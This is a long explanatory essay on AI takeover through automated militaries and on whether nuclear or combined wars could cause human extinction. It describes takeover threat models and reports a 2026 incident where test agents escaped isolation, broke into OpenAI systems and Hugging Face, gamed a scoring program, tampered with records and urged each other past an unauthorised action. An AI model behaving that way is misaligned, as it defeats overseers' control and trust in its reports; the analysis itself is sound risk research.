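A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines relies on the machines to obey him. In an AI takeover, the machines would obey no human, and an AI system would gain control of the world, or enough of it that people could never regain control. That would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived, and it could end in extinction.

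Developers can't reliably check what aims an AI system has picked up in training. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system might seek power even if it isn't hostile and nobody told it to. Military automation could give such a system weapons, though it doesn't create the wrong aims. Competition could push militaries to put software they poorly understand in charge of those weapons.

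### Weapons that already exist

To take over, an AI would need some way of acting on the physical world. Turchin wrote in 2018 that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed a superintelligence would create its own military infrastructure once it had worked out how proteins fold. He objected that a "mild superintelligence" might not have time for this and would instead use the military robots that people had already built. Two years later AlphaFold, a program with no general intelligence, could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, but nobody has used that ability to create a new kind of army. Turchin's point still holds, because seizing existing weapons could be much quicker than developing new ones.

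He also argues that a standing robot army lowers the intelligence needed to kill everyone. The program could be a few lines long: find a human, kill the human, repeat. If so, worrying about drones and worrying about superintelligence are largely the same, because even a fairly simple program could do what people feared a superintelligence would do.

The program is only that short because engineers have already done the hard work of building machines that can recognise, reach and kill people. A person or an AI would still have to get every machine to run it. Armies buy weapons from many manufacturers, keep them on separate networks and store many of them switched off. Turchin makes a good case that taking over an army needs less intelligence than building one, but a takeover might still need a great deal.

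Turchin and Denkenberger describe a threat from software well short of superintelligence. A computer virus with some AI could adapt itself to many kinds of machine and trick people into installing it. It would threaten the whole world only if the infected machines were spread across the world or could act at global range. Infecting a few nuclear control systems might be enough. They think an attack using robots could cause extinction if it affected billions of sophisticated, highly autonomous machines, far more than any army has.

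A takeover requires much less than extinction, though. An AI system would have to defeat or deter the people who could shut it down, and then keep its computers running. Until robots could run power stations and chip factories, it would need human workers, which would give it a reason to keep many people alive. An automated army could therefore make a takeover by force possible long before it could kill everyone. A country that had replaced its soldiers with machines would also have fewer people to send against them.

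### When an army would decide the outcome

Bogosian's main objection is that a superintelligent system would have other ways to gain power, such as manipulating people or building its own robots, so it wouldn't need anyone's army. He notes that people who work on AI safety seldom suggest making the world less vulnerable to a superintelligence, because they assume nothing could stop it once it reached the internet.

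He also doubts that autonomous weapons would be easy to steal. Armies already have good reason to protect their weapons from enemy hackers. Remotely controlled robots are probably easier to hack than autonomous ones, because they take orders over a communications link. A machine that could reason as well as the soldier it replaced should treat a strange order as suspect.

This is convincing for a system that is far better than humans at everything. It doesn't deal with weaker systems that might try something earlier. How much an army adds depends on how capable the system is when it makes its attempt:

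added risk = chance of an attempt × (chance of success with an army − chance of success without one)

The percentages in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| AI system | Success without an automated army | Success with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to seize an army or hold on to it | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| Able to seize an army, but not to win without one | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
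| Able to win without an army | 99% | 99% | None |

Military automation makes a large difference only for an AI system of intermediate ability, which might be able to take over a fleet's command software and hide there for weeks, but couldn't design a pathogen or build a robot factory. A weaker system might break into some military computers, but their operators would notice, cut the connections and restore the software. The strongest system could gain power through persuasion or deception, so removing the automated army would change very little.

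Bogosian's objection therefore holds if AI systems never reach this middle range, or pass through it before armies have many machines to seize. Nobody knows how long they would spend in it. If there is a 5% chance each year that a system in the middle range attempts a takeover, the chance of an attempt is about 2.5% over six months and about 40% over ten years. With the 50-point difference in the table, automated armies would add a little over one percentage point of takeover risk over six months and about 20 points over ten years.

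AI has improved quickly since Turchin wrote, and armies usually change slowly, which favours the lower figure. But the length of the dangerous period also depends on what armies do. If they connect their weapons to shared command software, the period would start earlier because a less capable AI could seize the weapons. Manual switches and separate networks would delay its start. Turchin mentions proposals for drones that turn themselves off after ten hours or can't leave a set area. Those limits would suit a small attack drone much better than a submarine that has to patrol for months.

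### Less testing and less understanding

Armed forces might hand over control to AI even if no AI system ever stole a weapon. Hendrycks and co-authors imagine leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back on military AI, and a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they go ahead. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how taking a terrible risk can look reasonable. If going ahead removes the danger of defeat, and losing control means extinction, a leader who wants to minimise expected harm should go ahead unless extinction is more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). A leader who expects defeat to destroy the country may not think extinction is that much worse.

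His rival can reason the same way. If both go ahead, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, assuming their risks are independent.

Competition also makes long testing risky, because the enemy may already be using its own system in the meantime. Testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a weapon fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000. A major software update could mean starting again, and the trials are informative only if they resemble a real war.

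Hendrycks and co-authors also describe how decisions could move to machines through a series of sensible steps. Officers ask an AI system for advice, find that it is usually better than their own judgment, and start following it. Then they let the system act alone where waiting for approval would mean losing a battle. Eventually they can't tell why it acts as it does. This would let clashes escalate too fast for people to stop. It would also remove a safeguard against takeover, because commanders who no longer understood why their forces were moving might not notice that the system was using them for its own purposes.

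Better software wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that early AI systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. Aguirre also points out that two safeguards conflict. A weapon that can disobey illegal orders protects against a tyrant, but it may also disobey people who try to correct it. A weapon that always obeys would accept correction, but it would also carry out a tyrant's illegal orders. A partial solution would be to let weapons refuse orders to attack but not orders to stop. However, an enemy who learned how to send the stop command could then disarm the whole force, so armies would have a strong reason to leave that command out.

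Bogosian expects armies to insist on reliable weapons. They have a strong incentive to, but it hasn't always been enough. The US Navy entered the Second World War having barely tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, because each torpedo was so expensive. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took until late 1943 to fix it.

He also cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which a race to build advanced AI is safer when the competitors don't know how far the others have got, so military secrecy might help a little. But he accepts that an arms race would probably increase the risk of AI with the wrong aims. He also argued that armies weren't driving AI research, because the best of it took place in universities and technology companies. That distinction no longer holds, because the companies now supply the armies.

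### Frontier models and the incidents of 2026

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make frontier models (the most capable general AI systems). The following June it announced its network of AI agents for targeting. These steps bring military AI closer to the systems that people worried about takeover have in mind, but they don't put those systems in control of an army.

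One of these suppliers, OpenAI, lost control of some of its agents in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could find and use security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no human had told them to. A research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible.

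METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), counted about 1,200 agents in his summary of the findings. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days working together on ways to get the scoring program to accept it. This work included attempts to tamper with records of what they had done.

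The agents had misunderstood the scoring. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the answers they needed, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their results. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

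This has some bearing on the case for takeover, because the agents sought access and passwords for their general usefulness, as the argument about power-seeking predicts, even though they were only trying to pass a test. Their behaviour also undermines Bogosian's hope that a capable machine would question suspicious orders. In one exchange, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. The attempts to fool the scoring program also cast doubt on weapons testing, which depends on a system behaving in trials as it will in use.

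Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the managers handling a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. If a leading AI company can miss such signs in its own laboratory, an army that buys its models may miss them too.

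The incident is much weaker evidence about weapons. The agents controlled no drones and attacked no military systems, and breaking into a company's servers doesn't show that they could take over weapons on closed networks. Nothing in the published findings suggests that they were trying to hurt or rule over anyone. A model with its safeguards reduced for a hacking test may also behave differently from one that recommends targets. People stopped the agents after they got onto the internet, which is some evidence that escape isn't enough for a takeover, at least at this level of ability, though the agents weren't making a serious effort to survive.

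The inquiry was limited too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has since tightened its controls and delayed some training. A company can accept such a delay more easily than an army that expects an attack.

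### Practice for governing more powerful AI

If competition makes armies careless, agreements between them are the obvious remedy, and Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons are a good place to start. He calls governing them a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence. Both tasks involve rival governments, secrecy and machines that people may be unable to predict or control. Civilian bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, make agreement easier by leaving out military questions, which are the hardest part, so governments get no practice at them. Weapons that attack people are also unpopular with the researchers whose help armies need. In a poll on the Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of AI guidelines, avoiding an arms race in these weapons got more support than any other principle.

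In his reply to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Bogosian objected that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would deprive engineers of a chance to learn how to build them safely. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban all of them, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal machines. Bogosian also thought that a treaty on civilian AI or supercomputers would be easier to reach. Aguirre replied, more convincingly, that governments wouldn't learn how to negotiate military sacrifices from a treaty that required none.

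Bogosian and Aguirre also disagreed about precedents. Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned much about governing AI from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, from which he thinks governments did learn how to handle a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, which the treaty had no inspectors to catch. The lesson is useful but discouraging, since software is even easier to hide than a laboratory. Another commenter similarly argued that countries could develop autonomous weapons in secret more easily than nuclear or chemical ones.

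Other readers of the essay doubted the practice would be relevant, because the first very powerful AI might come from a company trying to make money or do science, and a weapons treaty wouldn't cover it. They also argued that a bad treaty might use up governments' willingness to negotiate a better one. Aguirre agreed that the first point was possible and said governments should prepare for several futures. He rejected the second because he expects one agreement to make the next easier.

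So far, governments haven't followed the order he had in mind. The United States and China have begun to discuss advanced AI before the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have finished. They evidently didn't need the weapons talks as a rehearsal to get started, although they have agreed on very little.

Limits on autonomous weapons could reduce the risk of takeover even if diplomats learned nothing from negotiating them, because an AI system can't seize weapons that nobody has built. The benefit would be greatest if AI systems spent a long time in the middle range of capability, where control of an army would decide whether a takeover succeeded. It would also depend on which countries accepted the limits. The United States and Russia opposed negotiations in 2026, and a treaty without them would leave two of the most important arsenals in place.

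## Whether a catastrophic war could end in extinction

To cause extinction, a war would have to kill nearly everyone before it ended, or leave the survivors unable to keep themselves alive. Wars end when one side gives up or neither can go on, and billions of people may still be alive then, many of them in countries that took no part. By contrast, an AI system that had seized control of the world could take centuries to kill the last people.

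According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, despite everything people tried in response.

### How large wars get

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. Aaron Clauset (2018), a computer scientist, fitted a curve to the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, the chance that a war kills at least *x* soldiers is roughly proportional to *x*^−0.53. One of these wars that has passed a given size therefore has about a 30% chance of reaching at least ten times that size (10^−0.53 ≈ 0.3). Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

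Clauset concluded that the long gap since the last world war doesn't yet show that large wars are becoming rarer, because quiet periods of this length are fairly common even if the underlying risk never changes. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a clear trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars have become less deadly once they start, and he thought small wars could grow into huge ones more easily than most people assume.

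When extended to wars larger than the world wars, Clauset's model gives a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, or roughly a 5% chance per century. The margin of error on that wait runs from a few centuries to more than ten thousand years. But the same model implies about a 1% chance per century of a war that kills 20 billion soldiers, which is impossible because that is more than twice the number of people alive.

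The statistics on past wars give reason to expect a deadlier war than the Second World War at some point, but they can't establish how many people it could kill. They cover wars fought almost entirely with conventional weapons, and they exclude civilians, who would make up most of the dead in a nuclear war. The maximum death toll depends on physical factors, such as how much food would grow afterwards.

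### Nuclear famine

Nuclear explosions kill people in and around the places they hit, but the danger to everyone else comes mainly from smoke. Scientific Frontline's *What Is* (2026) explains that soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it, which would lift the soot further, to 40 or 50 kilometres. No rain falls at that height to wash it out, so it could darken and cool the whole planet for years.

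Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led a 2022 study of how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In the worst case, five billion people would be on the brink of death, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Xia's team simulated the climate after six wars, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China. The percentages use the study's world population of 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010.

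| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
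| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The smallest of these wars would count as a global catastrophe if the threshold is ten million deaths, and the second would count even if the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. In the largest, farmland would cool by almost 15°C and crops would supply about 90% fewer calories three or four years after the war, but a fifth of humanity could still eat.

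How many people starve depends on politics as well as the weather. The table assumes that all international food trade stops and that countries still feed half of their usual livestock grain to animals. If people ate that grain instead, wasted no food at home and shared food fairly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. Nobody should expect that much sharing after a nuclear war, but the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths depends partly on these political assumptions. The study also leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, all of which could save lives. However, deaths could also be higher than estimated, because the study ignores shortages of fuel and fertiliser and assumes that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible.

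#### How much soot would rise

The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would rise too high for rain to remove. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated a war with 100 small nuclear weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Alan Robock and two colleagues, all of whom later worked on Xia's study, replied that the simulation used a suburban part of Atlanta with too little to burn and followed the fire for only 40 minutes. In simulations by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020), smoke soon washed out where fuel was sparse, but where fuel was very dense it rose high enough to cool the planet for years.

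Smoke from the Canadian forest fires of 2017 and the Australian ones of 2019–2020 heated up, rose and circled the globe for months. This supports the claim that soot can lift itself, but those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of it, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest scenario in the table. A 2025 study by the United States National Academies re-examined the whole question but didn't end the dispute.

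The disagreement matters much more for the number of deaths than for the risk of extinction. If Reisner is right, a nuclear war might starve relatively few people outside the countries that fought it. If Xia is right, it could starve most people alive, but more than a billion would still have food.

### From collapse to extinction

Those billion people would probably have lost electricity, fuel deliveries and working governments. Luisa Rodriguez investigated whether a collapse like that would kill them all. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water and power, failing together for more than six months. She judged how likely each of three starting points was to lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

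| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, from a war that also uses biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She expects many more deaths after the first ones. In the second case, famine and fighting over supplies might leave anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people alive. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food without industry. Everyone else could live off supplies in warehouses and shops for a year or more while they learned. The climate would also recover within about ten years, and the cooling would be milder in the Southern Hemisphere.

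Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people, if they included enough of both sexes. Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, not counting damage to the climate or infrastructure.

Much of Rodriguez's confidence comes from the survivors being scattered. Suppose eight million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people were in eight groups of a million, the chance would be 0.99^8, or about 92%. She finds the second calculation implausible because a group that large would be very unlikely to die out completely.

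This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, as she acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, the risk of extinction can't be lower than 5%, however many groups there are. A new pathogen or an enemy that deliberately hunts survivors might be that kind of threat, but a local drought is not.

#### Knowledge, coal and bad luck

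Survivors might not know how to feed themselves, since most city dwellers have never grown food. Rodriguez points to the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped members died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. She checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the facts that would have saved Franklin's men and other lost explorers. Hunting seals is much harder than reading about it, especially for people who are already hungry. Still, extinction would require almost everyone to fail, including people who already farm by hand.

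Exhausted resources threaten survivors' ability to rebuild more than their survival. The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and much of it is gone. William MacAskill, a philosopher, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for leaving coal in the ground partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it to industrialise again. They could at least salvage refined steel and copper from ruined cities. If humanity never rebuilt an industrial society, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe too.

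One commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a forum post by Jeffrey Ladish, thinks most collapses would not be permanent, but is much less sure of that than that a nuclear war wouldn't kill everyone at once. A society without advanced technology also couldn't deflect an asteroid. Another commenter mentions two models in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of the long-term future by 24% and 7%, and considers both figures too high. Even a 24% loss would be well below the 50% that Greaves treats as a reasonable minimum for an existential catastrophe.

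Rodriguez is most troubled by the objection that survivors could face repeated shocks. Natural disasters have rarely killed a large share of humanity. In 1931, the worst year of the last century, they killed just under 0.2% of the people alive. But if all the survivors lived in one part of Australia, a disaster that would be minor in a world of eight billion could kill them all. One reply to Ladish points out that refugees might overwhelm New Zealand, which is often proposed as a refuge.

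Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions, and some of her estimates of leftover supplies rest on sources she describes as poor. Her conclusion about the first two cases can hold despite large errors, because 800 million people is far more than 80,000, the upper end of her turning point. The third case starts with only ten times that upper figure, so a few mistakes could change the answer.

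### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of a stricter question than Rodriguez's. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They set aside motive and asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

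Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* compares a nuclear winter to the mass extinction that wiped out the dinosaurs, and expects it to kill most humans. According to Vermeer, bombing the most fuel-rich places on Earth would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that caused that extinction. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because a nuclear winter could kill most humans without killing everyone.

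The other two methods were more plausible routes to extinction. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but extinction would also require finding the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This second method comes closest to refuting the hypothesis, though it would be a secret industrial project rather than a war.

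To cause extinction by any of these methods, an AI system would need to have that aim, control the necessary physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgment that extinction isn't plausible unless someone is "intentionally seeking that outcome". If that is right, a war between states that both hope to survive is unlikely to cause extinction, even if it kills a very large number of people.

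The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could exterminate people later, by any method and at any speed. The group also doubts that three researchers can predict which methods a much more intelligent system would choose.

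Both criticisms are fair if the study is taken as a judgment about AI. They don't weaken its finding about nuclear war, because after an ordinary war no such ruler remains to pursue the survivors.

### Three weapons at once

RAND examined each method mainly on its own, but a world war might combine them. Turchin expects a third world war in the 2020s or 2030s to involve nuclear weapons, biological weapons and drone swarms. He doubts that any of them would cause extinction alone, but he thinks each would reach people the others miss. Nuclear weapons destroy cities and bunkers, pathogens spread to remote places, and drones kill people who are scattered or lightly protected. He suggests that drones could complete an extinction by killing people who survived the other two.

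The RAND report supports part of this. It suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people to cause extinction if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The survivors of one disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next.

Drones could complete humanity's extinction, but only after something else had killed almost everyone. Suppose a nuclear war and famine kill 80% of today's 8.2 billion people, as in Xia's worst case, leaving about 1.6 billion. If a pathogen then kills 90% of those and drones kill 90% of the rest, 16 million people are still alive, 200 times the upper end of Rodriguez's turning point. If the pathogen kills 99.99% instead, about 160,000 people remain, and drones that killed half of them would bring humanity close to that turning point.

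These calculations assume that each weapon kills a fixed share of whoever is left. Hunger would make people easier to infect, which would raise the share killed by an epidemic. But survivors of the first two weapons would mostly be in places that are hard to reach, and an epidemic spreads poorly between villages that have no contact.

#### What automation would add

Once drones outnumbered the people left to kill, the difficulty would be finding those people, and the price of a drone, which dominates Turchin's cost model, would hardly matter. If a long-range drone could search 100 square kilometres a day, a fleet of 10,000 could cover the world's 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land in about four months. The drone figures are invented, but they suggest that the search itself isn't impossible. Keeping 10,000 aircraft fuelled, repaired and supplied on every continent does look impossible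 after the factories and ports have stopped working, unless machines run those as well. Turchin lists submarines and the most remote islands as places where a few people might escape, though they would have to rebuild civilisation from nothing.

Automated weapons could also keep fighting after the governments that launched them no longer existed. Turchin compares lost drones to landmines, which go on killing long after a war, except that drones can move and look for new victims. Human soldiers have also fought on, such as Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer who held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974. A million abandoned drones would be far more dangerous, but without maintenance they would probably keep killing people for only weeks or months, and survivors could hide until most of them had failed.

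Factories may matter more than drones, because they could build a much larger nuclear arsenal. According to a calculation in one of the replies to Ladish, the United States and China could build millions of warheads in about a decade if they spent the same share of their income on arms as in the 1950s and put half of it into nuclear weapons. Robots that made the economy grow much faster could raise the number further. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons applies to the roughly 12,000 that exist, and an arsenal a hundred times as large would need a new analysis.

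In the wars that today's forces could fight, automation makes a catastrophe almost no more likely to end in extinction. It doesn't put more soot in the air or make crops fail for longer. A fully automated military economy, in which machines mined, manufactured and repaired without people, would change this. It would supply two of the four things on RAND's list: control of physical systems and the ability to keep going without humans. But someone or something would still have to intend to kill everyone. Turchin's world war is fought to unite the planet under one leadership, and he says the winner would have to eliminate its potential enemies or control them permanently. The winner could usually achieve its aim through control, without killing everyone.

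### What forecasters expect

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) about the risks of catastrophe and extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives each group's median forecasts for these outcomes by 2100. The last column divides one median by the other, so it is only a rough guide to what a typical forecaster thinks.

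| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Any cause | Specialists | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The specialists rated a nuclear catastrophe about 15 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters rated it more than 50 times as likely. In the forecasts for AI, catastrophe is only four to six times as likely as extinction. This smaller ratio fits the physical arguments, because a hostile AI system, unlike a nuclear winter, might pursue the survivors of a disaster. But the forecasters could have read those arguments, so their estimates don't independently confirm them.

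Estimates of the probability of extinction are much less reliable than those of catastrophe. One person who replied to Ladish puts the chance that nuclear weapons directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%, and another puts it at around one in a million over the next hundred years. The specialists' median is thousands of times higher than the second figure. Nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past extinctions, and Vermeer's team doubted that they were much use to policymakers. The tournament's definition of extinction also includes a world with 4,000 survivors, although Rodriguez puts the minimum for repopulation at no more than 1,000.

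In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about nuclear war alone. The median expert gave about a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These estimates are hard to compare with the tournament's because the survey used a lower death threshold and an earlier end date.

Neither survey's main forecasts separate out autonomous weapons, so they can't show how much of the risk from AI or nuclear war people attribute to automated forces. An older survey by Sam Clarke and colleagues came closer, because one of its scenarios was a war between humans that AI had made worse. But Clarke and his colleagues asked researchers to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say which kind was most likely, so the answers don't give the probability that such a war will happen. Center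 on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers every scenario the survey raised, and itself lists an extinction-level war among the possible misuses of AI.
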